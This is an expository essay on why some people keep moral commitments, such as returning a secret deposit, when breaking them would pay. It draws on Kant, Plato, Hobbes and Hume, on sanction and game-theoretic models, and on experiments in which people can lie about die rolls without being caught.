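# Why some people keep moral commitments when breaking them pays

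## The question: why keep a commitment when breaking it pays

A moral commitment is a settled undertaking or value that a person treats as binding on later choices, whether or not they promised it aloud. Keeping one usually takes little sacrifice, since other people reward good faith and make trouble for those who break it. Sometimes it takes a large sacrifice, and some people keep the commitment anyway. They return money that nobody could trace, or risk their lives to hide a stranger from the police. Others in the same position defect, meaning that they break a commitment, or exploit those who keep theirs, for a gain. Philosophers have argued since antiquity about what separates the two groups, and psychologists and economists have more recently run experiments on it.

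The German philosopher Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) described an unusually clear case. Suppose a friend gives you $10,000 in cash to look after, then dies without leaving any record of it. The money now belongs to the friend's heirs, but they are strangers to you and will never know about it, so you could keep it.

The case first appears in Kant's *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), where he uses it to test the rule of increasing one's fortune by every safe means. He argues that if everyone could deny a deposit that nobody can prove, there would be no deposits, so the rule would destroy itself. Kant told the story again in *On the Common Saying* (1793) and made keeping the money as tempting as he could. The trustee is a generous man who has lost everything through no fault of his own, and his wife and children are in want. The heirs are rich, hard-hearted and so wasteful that returning the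 money would do no more good than throwing it into the sea. Kant was sure that a child of eight or nine would still forbid the trustee to touch it, and that the only reason the child could give would be that it is wrong.

Kant did not question real children, and the child in his story judges only what is permissible, not what a hungry trustee would do. Kant admits that experience shows people mostly act on selfish principles.

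The details of Kant's case almost completely remove one kind of motive, external sanctions. An external sanction is a reward or punishment from other people, such as pay, a fine, praise or loss of reputation. An internal sanction comes from one's own feelings, such as pride, guilt or shame. A sanction account is any theory on which people keep commitments only because they expect external or internal sanctions. The heirs don't know about the deposit, so they can't punish the trustee for keeping it. But Kant points to two external sanctions that remain. Grateful heirs might reward the trustee or spread word of his honesty, and a ruined man who suddenly has money attracts suspicion. To remove these too, suppose the $10,000 is small enough to spend unnoticed and you can return it only in an unsigned envelope. Then nobody will think better or worse of you whatever you do.

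Cicero describes a similar case from Rome in *De Finibus*, a dialogue on ethics from the first century BC. A rich man had asked his friend Sextus Peducaeus to pass his estate to his widow. Nobody else knew of the request, not even the widow, but Peducaeus told her about it and gave her everything. Cicero contrasts him with Publius Sextilius Rufus, whose dead friend had written in his will that he had asked Sextilius to let the inheritance reach the friend's daughter. Sextilius denied the request and cited a law that limited what women could inherit. Cicero, who as a young man was present when Sextilius consulted his friends, reports that nobody believed the denial, and that Sextilius kept a very large sum and was never troubled by it.

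Cicero was using both men to argue against the Epicureans, who measured everything by pleasure, and he could hardly have known what was on Sextilius's conscience. Peducaeus is also an awkward example, as any historical one would be, because we know of him through a story that got out and has given him two thousand years of good reputation. If he had used the unsigned envelope, he would have left no evidence.

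### The ring of Gyges

A cynic would say that most of us would do what Sextilius did and that the rest hold back for fear of getting caught. In Plato's *Republic*, written in the fourth century BC, a young man named Glaucon argues the cynic's side as forcefully as he can, while telling Socrates that he does not believe it. He first sorts goods into three kinds: those we welcome for their own sake, such as harmless pleasures; those we welcome both for their own sake and for their results, such as health; and those we put up with only for their results, such as medical treatment and money-making. Socrates puts justice in the second group, but Glaucon says most people put it in the third. On his account, they would most like to do wrong without being punished and most fear being wronged without redress, so they settle for an agreement that nobody will do wrong or suffer it.

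Glaucon tells a story to show that people keep the compact unwillingly. A shepherd, an ancestor of Gyges of Lydia, finds a ring that can make him invisible. He uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king with her help and take the throne. Glaucon says that a just man and an unjust man would both do the same if each had such a ring. This is a prediction about behaviour that could be false, and he offers no evidence for it.

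In *The Invisible Foole*, the philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf (2009) points out that the ring made the shepherd invisible but not invulnerable, so a blind assassin with good hearing might still have killed him. He adds that the shepherd could instead have used the ring to rob people unseen and keep his good name. A shepherd who did that would be much more like the trustee with the $10,000.

Glaucon then describes a more extreme case than the secret deposit. He imagines a perfectly unjust man with a perfect reputation for justice, and with the offices, marriages and profits that follow from it. He compares him with a just man whom everybody believes to be a villain. The just man will be whipped, racked, blinded and finally crucified, and his name will never be cleared. Glaucon asks which of them is happier. He makes the case this extreme because as long as people honour the just man "we cannot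 be sure" whether he loves justice or the honours.

Glaucon's comparison adds a penalty for keeping a commitment, whereas secrecy only removes the penalty for breaking one. In the deposit case, this would mean that the whole town already believes you robbed your dead friend and will take your sending the envelope as proof. Kant gives a more believable version, in which a prince orders a man to give false testimony against an honourable person or be hanged immediately. Kant thinks the man might not dare to say whether he would refuse, but would have to admit that he could.

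### The Foole and the sensible knave

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679) raises the problem through a character he calls the Foole, in the chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature* of his *Leviathan* (1651). As Springborg (2010) notes in *Hobbes's Fool the Insipiens, and the Tyrant-King*, the Foole's opening line paraphrases the psalm about the fool who says in his heart that there is no God. The Foole says there is no such thing as justice. He accepts that people make covenants, or binding agreements, and that breaking one may be called injustice. But he denies that breaking one is against reason when it benefits the breaker, especially when the gain, such as a kingdom, is so large that the winner need no longer fear anyone.

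In the cases Hobbes considers, the Foole decides whether to perform after the other party has already done so. He has had his benefit, and performing now would only leave him worse off. Your friend, too, has already trusted you and, being dead, has nothing more to give. Hobbes replies that a man who thinks this way cannot count on anyone keeping him as an ally. Vanderschraaf combines the two characters into an "Invisible Foole", who can hide his offences and denies that being just brings any good of its own. Anyone who could keep the $10,000 without any qualms fits this description.

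David Hume's character is the most ordinary of the three and perhaps the most troubling. In the conclusion of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume describes a "sensible knave" who agrees that honesty is the best policy in general. The knave nearly always follows the rule, but breaks it when doing so would enrich him without noticeably harming society. He does not want a throne, and no one would pick him out from his honest neighbours. Because a competent knave also has a long record of good conduct, such a record is weak evidence that someone is not a knave.

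Hume admits that it will be hard to find a convincing answer for anyone who thinks this reasoning needs one. He then appeals to feeling. Decent people have an antipathy to treachery that no profit can outweigh, and the knave, however successful, has given up a character he could respect for "worthless toys and gewgaws". But this appeal can persuade only people who already feel that antipathy. Kant, whose moral theory is very different from Hume's, makes nearly the same observation in a footnote to the 1793 essay. He grants that wrongdoing can make a person miserable with self-reproach, but only if that person is already virtuous or becoming so. The misery is an effect of virtue, so it cannot be what makes anyone virtuous in the first place. If Hume and Kant are right, a theory that attributes good conduct to the fear of guilt still has to explain why one person feels guilt when Sextilius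 did not.

### Three questions

When people keep commitments they would gain by breaking, we can ask why they do it, whether they have good reason to, and how they came to be people who do. The answer to the first question is an explanation, the answer to the second is a justification, and the answer to the third is an account of how someone acquires the disposition.

The old arguments mix these questions together. Morris and Singpurwalla (2013), in *Ring of Gyges*, separate two claims in Glaucon's speech: that anyone with the ring would choose injustice, and that anyone would be right to. The claims are independent, since people might all use the ring even though they ought not to, and a man like Sextilius might keep a secret deposit even after a philosopher proved that everyone has reason to return it. Most of the replies they survey address justification. Some philosophers deny that justice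 is a mere bargain. Others deny that happiness consists in wealth and power, and Kant's followers deny that a person's own happiness is their only source of reasons. These replies don't explain what moved Peducaeus. Explanation and acquisition come first here because those are the questions that evidence from laboratories and real lives can help answer.

Acquisition gets less attention than the other two, though Plato already raises it. When Glaucon has finished, his brother Adeimantus complains that fathers urge their sons to be just by praising the good name that justice earns. The rewards he lists are public office and advantageous marriages, crops and flocks from the gods, and, according to some poets, an eternal drinking party in the afterlife. A boy who accepts these lessons learns only why he should seem just. Adeimantus says, in a passage that Vanderschraaf quotes, that with better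 teaching each person would be "his own best guardian". Kant similarly complains that the teachers and preachers of his day taught virtue by its advantages and then wondered at the poor results. Neither complaint is based on a comparison of children taught in the two ways. Still, parents do teach with praise and scolding, and some of their children grow up to return the envelope. How that happens needs explaining as much as the adult's choice does.

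### Why good conduct under observation proves so little

Suppose one trustee cares about carrying out the dead friend's wish and another cares only about reputation. If both know that a lawyer holds a copy of the receipt, both will pay. Anyone watching learns that the lawyer's copy works as a safeguard, but can't tell which trustee cares about the wish.

Bayes' rule makes this exact. After you see the money returned, the odds that the trustee is the caring kind are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the chance that a caring trustee would return it to the chance that a reputation-minded one would. For illustration, suppose both would return the money 99 times in 100 when the lawyer is watching. The ratio is then 1, so the odds don't change, however many returns you see. Suppose instead that in secret the caring trustee would return it 90 times in 100 and the reputation-minded one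 10 times in 100. The ratio is then 9, so learning of one secret return changes even odds to nine to one.

A test of motive therefore needs a situation in which the possible motives would lead to different acts. If no one would find out that the trustee hadn't sent the envelope, a trustee who cared only about reputation would have no reason to send it. One who cared about the friend would still send it, but so would one who wanted to avoid feeling guilty, so secrecy can't distinguish those two motives.

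Asking the trustee is not much help either. The philosopher Christian Garve, whom Kant was answering in 1793, had written that he could not conceive how anyone could be aware of having done a duty quite unselfishly. Kant agreed that nobody can be certain of it, because nobody can observe the absence of a hidden thought of advantage. He even allowed that perhaps no one has ever acted from duty alone. But he thought people can notice that they are striving to act that way and that they are giving up things they want. This limit on introspection is sensible, and it applies to every first-person account of why someone behaved well.

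### Resisting rewards and answering to reasons

A commitment worth having holds when you are offered rewards for breaking it, but leaves you open to good reasons for changing your mind. Suppose someone who has guessed your secret offers to split the money with you, then to double it, and you still intend to send the envelope. Your refusal alone doesn't make the commitment a good one, because a fanatic would refuse too.

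A bigger bribe changes what you would gain, but not whose money it is, what your friend asked or what you agreed to. A reason changes your view of one of those things. For example, you might find a letter in which your friend names a different recipient, or learn that the cash was stolen from a neighbour. Or the heirs, once you have told them everything, might say that they would like you to keep it. Hobbes treats this last case as a true release, since a person who has openly agreed to what you do suffers no injury from it. He is stricter about excuses that people discover late. Some writers held that one need not keep faith with heretics, and Hobbes answers that a fault big enough to cancel a covenant should have been big enough to prevent it. So if you knew that the heirs were spendthrifts when you accepted the money, you cannot use that as an excuse now.

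It can be hard to tell a temptation from a reason. Kant's trustee has hungry children, and the heirs will waste every cent. Kant regards the pull to keep the money as temptation, but someone who judges acts purely by their results might well call the same facts a strong reason. One way to check is to imagine that the hungry children belong to somebody else and ask whether the trustee would still find the argument for diverting the money to them convincing. A trustee who would is at least responding to a reason, good or bad, while one who is convinced only when their own family benefits has probably yielded to the reward. The check is imperfect, because many people believe that parents owe their own children something extra. It works better alongside Hobbes's point about late excuses, which is to ask whether the trustee could have made the same argument to the friend on the day the friend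 handed over the money.

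## What rewards and punishments can explain

Rewards and punishments explain a good deal of honest behaviour, probably more than Glaucon's story of the ring suggests. People may keep a commitment because they could be caught breaking it, because they value future dealings and looking trustworthy, or because they would feel guilty if they broke it. Each of these reasons explains some good conduct that the earlier ones don't.

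### The chance of getting caught

The simplest version treats wrongdoing as a gamble. Let G be what you gain by defecting, p the chance that someone catches you, and L what you would then lose, including the gain itself if you have to give it back. If you care about nothing else and don't mind risk, you should defect when

G > p × L.

The economist Gary Becker built the modern economic theory of crime on this comparison in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He later recalled that he began thinking about it when he was late for a student's oral exam and had to choose between paying for a car park and parking illegally on the street. He weighed how likely and how large a fine would be against the price of the car park, and parked illegally.

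Suppose there is a one in ten chance that somebody finds a receipt for your dead friend's $10,000, and that you would then lose $50,000 in repayment, legal costs and lost business. The expected loss is $5,000, so it pays to keep the money. It stops paying if the possible loss rises above $100,000 or the chance of discovery rises above one in five. If a lawyer has a copy of the receipt, discovery is nearly certain, which is why both kinds of trustee then hand over the money. But if discovery is impossible, the expected loss is zero whatever the penalty, and it would pay to keep even one dollar.

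Becker allowed that people facing the same odds may act differently. As Dal Bó and Terviö (2008) point out in *Self-Esteem, Moral Capital, and Wrongdoing*, his model includes a number for each person's disposition to commit crimes, which it takes as given.

### Dealing with the same people again

Hume describes two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each needs the other's help with the harvest, and neither feels any kindness for the other. The farmer whose corn ripens later would have to help first, but he expects no help in return once his neighbour's harvest is in. So he stays at home, and they both lose their crops.

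If the farmers expect to be neighbours for years, they have more to think about. Suppose that each of them gets 3 when both cooperate and 1 when both defect, and that someone who defects alone gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. In a single round you do better by defecting whatever the other person does, so two self-interested people end up with 1 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that you keep meeting, and that your partner cooperates until you defect once and never cooperates again after that. Let w be the weight you give to the next round compared with this one. It is the chance that there will be a next round, reduced further if you are impatient. Cooperating throughout is worth

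3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w).

If you defect now, you get 5 once. From then on your partner always defects, so the best you can do is defect too and get 1 each time:

5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3/(1 − w) ≥ 5 + w/(1 − w). Multiplying both sides by (1 − w) gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least 0.5. Defecting gains 2 today but loses 2 in every later round, so a patient person does at least as well by cooperating if they expect, on average, at least one more round.

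The argument that keeping agreements is in a person's own interest goes back to Hobbes's reply to the Foole, who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever he benefits. Hobbes says that a society would keep such a man only by mistake, that he can't sensibly rely on such mistakes, and that he will perish if it expels him. Hume similarly says that anyone who makes a promise accepts the penalty of never being trusted again if he breaks it. Vanderschraaf extends the calculation to a whole community, whose members change partners over time and refuse to cooperate with anyone who has cheated an innocent person.

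The community has to know who the cheats are. In a computer simulation by Gaylord and D'Andria, people swapped lists of known cheats whenever they met, and this gossip was enough for cooperators to do better than cheats. But everyone in the simulation told the truth. When Vanderschraaf allowed the cheats to put their victims' names on their lists, they did better than the cooperators.

Other conditions matter too. If everyone is rational and it is common knowledge that there can be at most a million dealings, nobody has a reason to cooperate in the last one. That removes the reason to cooperate in the one before, and so on back to the first. Even when the future is long and open-ended, a community in which everybody always defects is also stable, because nobody gains by being the only one to cooperate. So Hobbes can show that keeping covenants may be reasonable, but whether it is reasonable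 for the Foole depends partly on how his neighbours behave.

### Looking trustworthy

Repeated dealings reward only the acts that other people find out about. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier argued that character can earn a reward too, because other people can partly see it. He compared a straightforward maximiser, who defects whenever it benefits them, with a constrained maximiser. The constrained maximiser cooperates with anyone they take to be constrained as well, even when defecting would benefit them more, and defects against everyone else.

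Suppose each person gets 2/3 if both cooperate and 1/3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the other gets 0. Half the population is constrained, the other half are straightforward maximisers, and people meet at random. Let c be the chance that two constrained people recognise each other and cooperate when they meet. Let e be the chance that a straightforward maximiser exploits a constrained person when they meet. In all other meetings, both people defect and get 1/3.

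The constrained person starts from this 1/3. Half of their meetings are with other constrained people, where cooperation adds 1/3 with chance c, and this is worth c/6 on average. The other half are with straightforward maximisers, who take away the 1/3 with chance e, and this costs e/6. So the constrained person averages

1/3 + c/6 − e/6.

The straightforward maximiser also starts from 1/3. In the half of their meetings that are with constrained people, they gain an extra 2/3 with chance e, so they average

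1/3 + e/3.

The constrained person does better if c/6 − e/6 is greater than e/3, or c > 3e. Recognising a fellow cooperator has to be more than three times as likely as falling victim to a cheat. If the chances are 80% and 20%, constrained people average 0.43 and straightforward maximisers 0.40. At 60% and 30%, the maximisers do better, averaging 0.43 to the constrained people's 0.38. The threshold also depends on how common constrained people are. It falls to about 2.1 when they make up nine tenths of the population and rises to 11 when they make up one tenth, so they have to be much better at telling cooperators from cheats when they are rare.

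Your friend could have left the $10,000 deposit with someone else, and presumably chose you because you seemed honest. If being an honest person brings rewards, you received some of them while he was alive.

Gauthier's argument does not explain how people could see each other's dispositions. The economist Robert Frank offered an answer in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that also addresses a puzzle about guilt. *Guilt*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a mind that usually behaves morally but takes selfish opportunities without compunction. Such a mind would avoid a heavy psychological burden and could calculate more freely when to be moral, so it is hard to see why people feel guilt. Frank argues that emotions work as commitment devices, which bind us in advance by changing what we will later want to do. He imagines two people who could open a successful restaurant together if each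 could trust the other not to cheat undetected. Someone who would feel terrible about cheating is a good partner, and will get the offer if the feeling shows in their face and manner and is hard to fake.

Anger can bind people in the same way. In another of Frank's examples, a man would lose $300 in earnings by going to court over a stolen $200 briefcase. A thief can safely take the briefcase if he knows the owner is rational, but he has reason to avoid an owner he knows will be furious enough to go to court anyway.

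### Conscience as a cost

Frank's honest partner refrains from cheating even when it is safe, because cheating would feel bad. John Stuart Mill had already classed such feelings as a kind of sanction in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He counted God's rewards and punishments among the external sanctions, and described the internal one as the pain we feel when we violate a duty. He thought we acquire this feeling, and that it grows out of many others, including sympathy, fear, religious feeling and memories of childhood. In his account, a person has to break through a "mass of feeling" to do wrong, and will probably feel it afterwards as remorse.

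If C is the cost of the guilt you would feel and the pride you would lose, the inequality becomes

G > p × L + C.

The new term, C, does not depend on getting caught. When p is zero, you return the money if C is worth more than $10,000 to you and keep it if C is worth less. Presumably C was large for Peducaeus and small for Sextilius. A sanction account can now explain the unsigned envelope, which it could not do in the first three steps.

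Economists have put this idea to practical use. Kaplow and Shavell (2007), in *Moral Rules, the Moral Sentiments, and Behavior*, treat guilt and the feeling of virtue as negative and positive utility, and ask which acts a society should attach them to, given that instilling them takes resources. Ayres, Bankman and Hemel (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Guilt and Shame*, point out that people who would feel guilty about breaking rules need less policing. They also count the guilt of those who break the rules anyway as a loss to society. For example, about half of New York's bus riders don't pay the fare, and the paper notes that making buses free would be one way to reduce their guilt.

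Other economists think the punishment comes from what people believe about themselves. In Dal Bó and Terviö's model, a person faces a series of temptations, such as bribes, and enjoys believing that they are a good type, someone whose unconscious impulses favour resisting. They don't know their own type, so they learn about it from their own actions. Good types always resist, while bad types always give in if they make no effort and sometimes even when they try.

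Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that you are a good type, and that a bad type who tries to resist temptation succeeds half the time. If you make no effort, your behaviour reveals your type, so you have a 50% chance of learning that you are bad. If you try, that chance falls to 25%. The other 75% of the time you resist, and your confidence that you are good rises to two thirds. Your average confidence afterwards is 50% either way (75% of two thirds is a half). Trying therefore makes sense only if you dislike the risk of bad news about yourself, and Dal Bó and Terviö have to assume that you do.

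Dal Bó and Terviö call a good self-image "moral capital", because building it takes sacrifice and its benefits last. Under certain conditions, people who think better of themselves also become more willing to resist temptation, and those who have given in have less self-image left to protect. A clerk who takes bribes during an economic crisis may therefore keep taking them after it ends. This is a plausible account of how people slide into corruption, but they openly leave aside why anyone enjoys thinking of themselves as good and what counts as wrong.

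A model of guilt also has to specify what causes it. In the game theorist Battigalli's model, you let another person down if your choice leaves them with less money than they expected, and your guilt may depend on how much less. This works well for ordinary broken promises. But the heirs in Kant's story expect nothing, so a trustee who keeps the deposit doesn't let them down in this sense. A trustee who feels guilty towards them must be responding to something else, such as the fact that the money is theirs.

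### When nobody will find out

The first two steps don't apply to the deposit because it is secret and your friend will never deal with you again. Vanderschraaf looked for reasons that might restrain even his Invisible Foole, who can hide his crimes with a magic ring. One is that the ring might stop working, and people might then never forgive anyone who had used it. Another is that victims who can't identify the culprit might stop cooperating with everybody, leaving the Foole nobody to exploit. He considers both reasons inconclusive because the Foole has no particular reason to expect people to react so harshly. The second reason also doesn't apply to the deposit, because the heirs don't know they have lost anything and will trust people as much as before.

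The first reply is more useful to a sanction theorist. In real life, nobody can be sure that the chance of discovery is zero. If exposure would cost you $500,000 in lost trust, even a chance just over 2% means that you should expect to lose more than you gain by keeping the $10,000. You might also suspect that wishful thinking has made your estimate too low, and decide that it is safer never to calculate. This may well explain why many people are honest in private. It also implies that they should become less honest as they become surer of secrecy, which experiments on safe cheating can test.

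People sometimes ignore the fact that their actions will have no later consequences. Elster notes in *Explaining Social Behavior* that people retaliate against those who hurt them even in anonymous experiments with a partner they will never meet again. A sanction theorist can say that they learned the habit in ordinary life, where retaliation protects them, and carried it into the laboratory. But on that explanation, they act from a habit that past sanctions produced, not because they expect a sanction now.

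Gauthier's and Frank's arguments show why it pays to be trustworthy, which may help explain why trustworthy people exist, but they don't explain what such people are thinking about when they act honestly. Caring for children helps spread a parent's genes, yet a parent who gets up at night for a crying baby is usually thinking about the baby. Frank accepts this distinction, and his theory depends on it. If honest people wanted only the profits of honesty, they would cheat whenever it was safe, and others would not see signs of trustworthiness in their faces.

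Gauthier also claimed that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Derek Parfit had already given a reason for doubt in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), with an example adapted from Thomas Schelling. A robber threatens to shoot your children one by one unless you open the safe. You take a drug that makes you temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer work on you. Taking the drug was rational, but what you do under its influence is still irrational. Similarly, becoming someone who keeps commitments to the dead may have benefited you, but that alone doesn't give you a reason to keep one now, when your friend is dead and you could gain money by breaking it.

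It may also be hard to become trustworthy for the sake of the profits. Elster describes states that are essentially by-products, which people can't reach by actions aimed only at reaching them. In an example he takes from Montaigne, the Spartans agreed that Aristodemus had faced danger more bravely than anyone else in a battle, but refused him the prize because he had been trying to clear his name after an earlier disgrace. A person who cultivates honesty to attract business partners has a similar problem, since the partners want someone who is honest for other reasons.

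### A pill for guilt

The remaining punishment to consider is a guilty conscience. Suppose someone offers you a free, harmless pill that will remove all guilt about keeping this one deposit and change nothing else about you. If guilt is only an unpleasant feeling, you should welcome the pill as you would an anaesthetic before an operation, because you could take it, keep the $10,000 and feel fine. The pill could also give you a false memory of having sent the envelope, so that your self-image wouldn't suffer either.

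Many people who would return the money would probably also refuse the pill. Asked why, they would say that the money belongs to the heirs and that taking the pill wouldn't change that. If so, they would not be returning the money just to avoid feeling bad.

Placebo pills can reduce guilt a little. Researchers made 109 healthy volunteers feel guilty and then gave some of them pills, telling one group that the pills were placebos (Sezer, Locher and Gaab, 2022, *Deceptive and open-label placebo effects in experimentally induced guilt*). Those who took a placebo felt less guilty than those who got no treatment, by about half a standard deviation. The trial measured only how people felt, so it doesn't show who would take such a pill in order to do wrong.

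Some people might keep moral commitments because they fear their own conscience. An anonymous commenter on Sanchez's blog wrote that this fear was often the only thing that stopped them from treating someone badly, and that they would have removed their conscience if it did not usually lead to decisions in their interest. One comment is slight evidence, but an explanation based on rewards and punishments seems to fit this person well. However, such an explanation has to fit everyone who keeps a commitment.

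Almost anyone would also be glad to lose some kinds of guilt. Loewenstein and O'Donoghue propose "guilt-free zones", where people who will sometimes give in to a vice anyway can enjoy it without feeling bad. This is sensible for someone who torments themselves over a slice of cake, but it would be absurd for trustees who want to keep deposits for themselves, even though their guilt might be just as strong.

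A sanction theorist could reply that the pill would make you less trustworthy and so lose you future partners, but this pill affects only one secret act. They could also say that you would feel guilty about taking it, but the pill can remove that guilt too, and $10,000 easily outweighs a few seconds of discomfort while you swallow. A better answer, based on Mill's account, is that years of training may have attached bad feelings to anything that resembles cheating, so you recoil from taking the pill. That could be true of many people. But then you refuse because you feel an aversion now to the act itself, not because you expect to feel guilty later, since you know that you would feel fine.

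### What guilt is about

Joseph Butler, an English clergyman and later a bishop, gave a more general argument in his *Fifteen Sermons* (1726) against the view that everything we do comes from self-love, the desire for our own happiness. Butler replied that we get pleasure from particular things because we already want them, so a person who wanted only to be happy would have nothing to take pleasure in. Food pleases a hungry person, and revenge pleases someone who wants an enemy to suffer.

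The argument also applies to pain. If you did not care at all about your friend's trust or the heirs' claim, it is hard to see why betraying them would hurt. So the wish to avoid guilt seems to depend on a concern you already have, much as Kant thought that self-reproach depends on some virtue. Isaac (1995), in *Morality, Maximization, and Economic Behavior*, cites Butler against the worry that economics reduces morality to selfishness. He adds the philosopher David Schmidtz's remark that the psychic rewards we get from helping others prove that we care directly about their welfare.

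Butler's argument falls short of proof. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson replied in *Unto Others* (1998) that someone might want food, or other people's welfare, only for the pleasure it brings. Some pleasures and pains also need no earlier desire. A baby enjoys a sweet taste the first time, and a child whose parents scold him for taking coins may come to feel dread near an open purse without caring whose coins they are. Butler's argument can't rule out that an adult's conscience is a more elaborate version of this dread. The pill helps test that possibility, because someone who wanted to return the money only to feel good would accept the pill as an easier way to get that feeling.

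Dread and guilt also seem to be about different things. Philosophers usually hold that guilt includes the thought that one has done something morally wrong. *Guilt without Perceived Wrongdoing* disputes this with the case of a truck driver who hits a child that has run into the road. He did nothing wrong and may know it, yet he feels something that the paper classes as guilt. If this is right, Butler's point needs a small change. The driver need not think that he did wrong, but he would hardly feel this way if he didn't care about the child.

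Guilt can also push people towards the sanctions they are supposed to avoid. Ayres and colleagues observe that guilt may lead someone to confess to a crime, while fear of shame may make them hide it better. A sanction theorist can describe confession as a way to relieve guilt, but it is an odd way to do that unless the guilty person also thinks they owe somebody something.

Even a formal model that treats guilt as a penalty may need a separate standard of right and wrong. In *A Model of Guilt and Temptation*, a person ranks options both by how tempting they are and by what they think they ought to choose, and feels guilt when their choice departs from the second ranking. The size of the penalty measures how strongly guilt deters this person, but it doesn't explain why they think they ought to choose one option over another.

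### Writing every motive as a utility

A determined sanction theorist can still reply that you must have preferred whatever you did, so you were maximising your utility. No example can refute this reply. If you refused the pill, the theorist will say that refusing gave you more utility than taking it.

Isaac is sympathetic to the mathematics. If someone's choices are consistent in the right way, an economist can describe them as maximising some function, and that function can include moral motives alongside money and comfort. Here are two functions that a trustee might have:

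- U₁ = money kept − cost of guilt felt
- U₂ = money kept + value of the heirs' getting what is theirs

Suppose the last term in each utility function is worth $15,000 to the trustee. Without a pill, both trustees return the $10,000, so we couldn't tell them apart by their behaviour so far. If they are offered the pill, the first trustee takes it and keeps the money, while the second still sends it to the heirs. Both maximise utility, but only the first is responding to a sanction. The second trustee's utility depends on what happens to the heirs, whether or not the trustee feels good about it.

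The reply keeps the word "utility" but gives up the claim that made a sanction account interesting. Isaac argues that utility maximisation has no empirical content until someone specifies what people are trying to get. For example, some diners leave tips in restaurants they will never visit again. An economist could invent a taste for tipping, but this would explain nothing else. A taste for fair exchange would be a better explanation because it also predicts how the same person will behave when no waiter is involved. Once economists specify motives this way, concern for the heirs is a possible motive like any other, and they have to find out whether people have it.

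A psychological version of the reply appeals to how the brain chooses. *Elster's Eclecticism on Emotion* (2021) argues that there must be some mechanism for weighing any behaviour against any other that might replace it, and that options compete in it according to the reward they promise. This reward also governs unconscious processes, even during sleep. Everything that moves us may pass through such a mechanism, but "reward" then means whatever gives an option its weight, and the heirs' claim could give the envelope its weight. This leaves open whether a trustee cares about the heirs or only about feeling good.

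Sanction theorists can fairly point out that most people have a price. Someone who returns $10,000 might keep $10 million, as if a large enough gain could outweigh conscience. Elster observes that the stakes in real life are seldom high enough to show whether a person would refuse any amount or would give in for a very large one. But even if we knew someone's price, we still wouldn't know what they were giving up by accepting it. People also limit what they will sacrifice for their friends, and they can still care about them.

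## What people do when cheating is safe

Glaucon predicted that anyone who could do wrong unseen would do it. A sanction theorist who explains honesty by the risk of discovery should at least expect people to become less honest as they become surer of secrecy. Economists and psychologists have since given tens of thousands of people a chance to cheat without being identified.

### Rolling a die in private

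In the best-known method, used in *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2008), students in Zurich rolled a die at the end of an unrelated experiment and reported the first number they rolled. Students who reported a number from 1 to 5 received that many Swiss francs, worth about 80 cents each at the time, and those who reported a 6 received nothing. The experimenters stayed out of the room and told the students to roll several more times to check that the die was fair, so the number left showing would not reveal the first roll.

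We can't tell whether a particular student who reports a 5 is lying, but we can estimate how many students in a group lied, because an honest group would report each number about one sixth of the time. Of 389 students taking part for the first time, about 65 should have rolled a 5, but 136 reported one. So roughly half of the reported 5s were lies.

Only 6.4% of the students reported a 6, and they were presumably telling the truth, since a 6 paid nothing. Honest people roll a 6 only one time in six, so an estimated 39% of the students were honest, about six times the share who reported a 6. At most 22% were willing to lie for the full amount. This figure comes from reports of a 5, which exceeded the expected share by about 18 percentage points. That excess has to be multiplied by 6/5 because some students who were willing to lie rolled a 5 and didn't need to. Others lied for less than the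 full amount, since 27% reported a 4 when only 17% should have rolled one.

Some partial liars might have been too modest to claim the maximum. To check, the experimenters let 34 other students choose any payment from 0 to 5 francs without rolling a die, so they could take the maximum without lying. Of these, 29 took the full 5 francs, so modesty probably explains only a little of the partial lying.

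Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi also tested stronger secrecy. Each student took their winnings out of an envelope holding five coins, sealed the rest in a second envelope and dropped it in a box by the door, so the experimenters couldn't find out what a particular student had claimed. About 33% took all five coins, compared with 29% of students whose envelopes the experimenters could trace, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

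Experience made a larger difference. Among 111 students who took part twice, the share reporting a 4 or a 5 rose from 52% the first time to 77% the second. They may have become surer that nobody was checking, as a sanction theorist would expect. They may also have concluded that everybody else was lying, since repeat participants expected many more false reports than newcomers did.

Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 studies that used this method or close variants, such as coin flips. The studies had 44,390 participants in 47 countries, including children, bankers and nuns. If the best report paid $1 and the worst paid nothing, honest people would take home 50 cents on average, and people who always lied to get the most money would take home $1. On that scale, the participants took home about 62 cents, so they gave up about three quarters of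 what they could have gained by lying.

An average like this doesn't show how many people lied, because it would be the same whether a quarter lied as much as they could or everyone lied a little. Experiments in which each person reports many coin flips are more informative, since nobody wins every time by luck. Abeler and colleagues found that fewer than one in 20 participants claimed to have won every flip.

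Larger rewards hardly changed the results. The most a person could gain by lying ranged from a few cents to $50, and each extra dollar moved the average report by about half a percent or less of the distance between honesty and full lying. People also didn't lie more when they reported repeatedly, which suggests that the big increase among the returning Zurich students may not be typical. However, Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig reviewed 565 experiments in *The Truth About Lies* and concluded that the size of the reward does matter. Their review also covered other tasks, including games in which one participant profits by misleading another.

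### Being honest and being seen as honest

Abeler and colleagues found that eleven theories of why people leave this money behind fitted the combined data, so they ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to choose between them.

In one experiment, people drew from an urn and earned more for reporting a high draw. When the experimenters raised the share of high draws in the urn from 10% to 60%, the share of people with a low draw who lied about it rose by almost 30 percentage points. A false report of a high draw is more believable when high draws are common. If people disliked only the act of lying, this change should have made no difference, because the lie is the same either way.

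Another experiment changed how many high reports participants expected from others. Those who expected many more were no more likely to make one themselves, which counts against the idea that people lie to keep up with others.

Abeler and colleagues then had a computer make the draw, so that they could check whether each report was true, but not who had made it. People lied significantly less. Nobody reported a lower draw than they got, as someone might do to seem indifferent to money.

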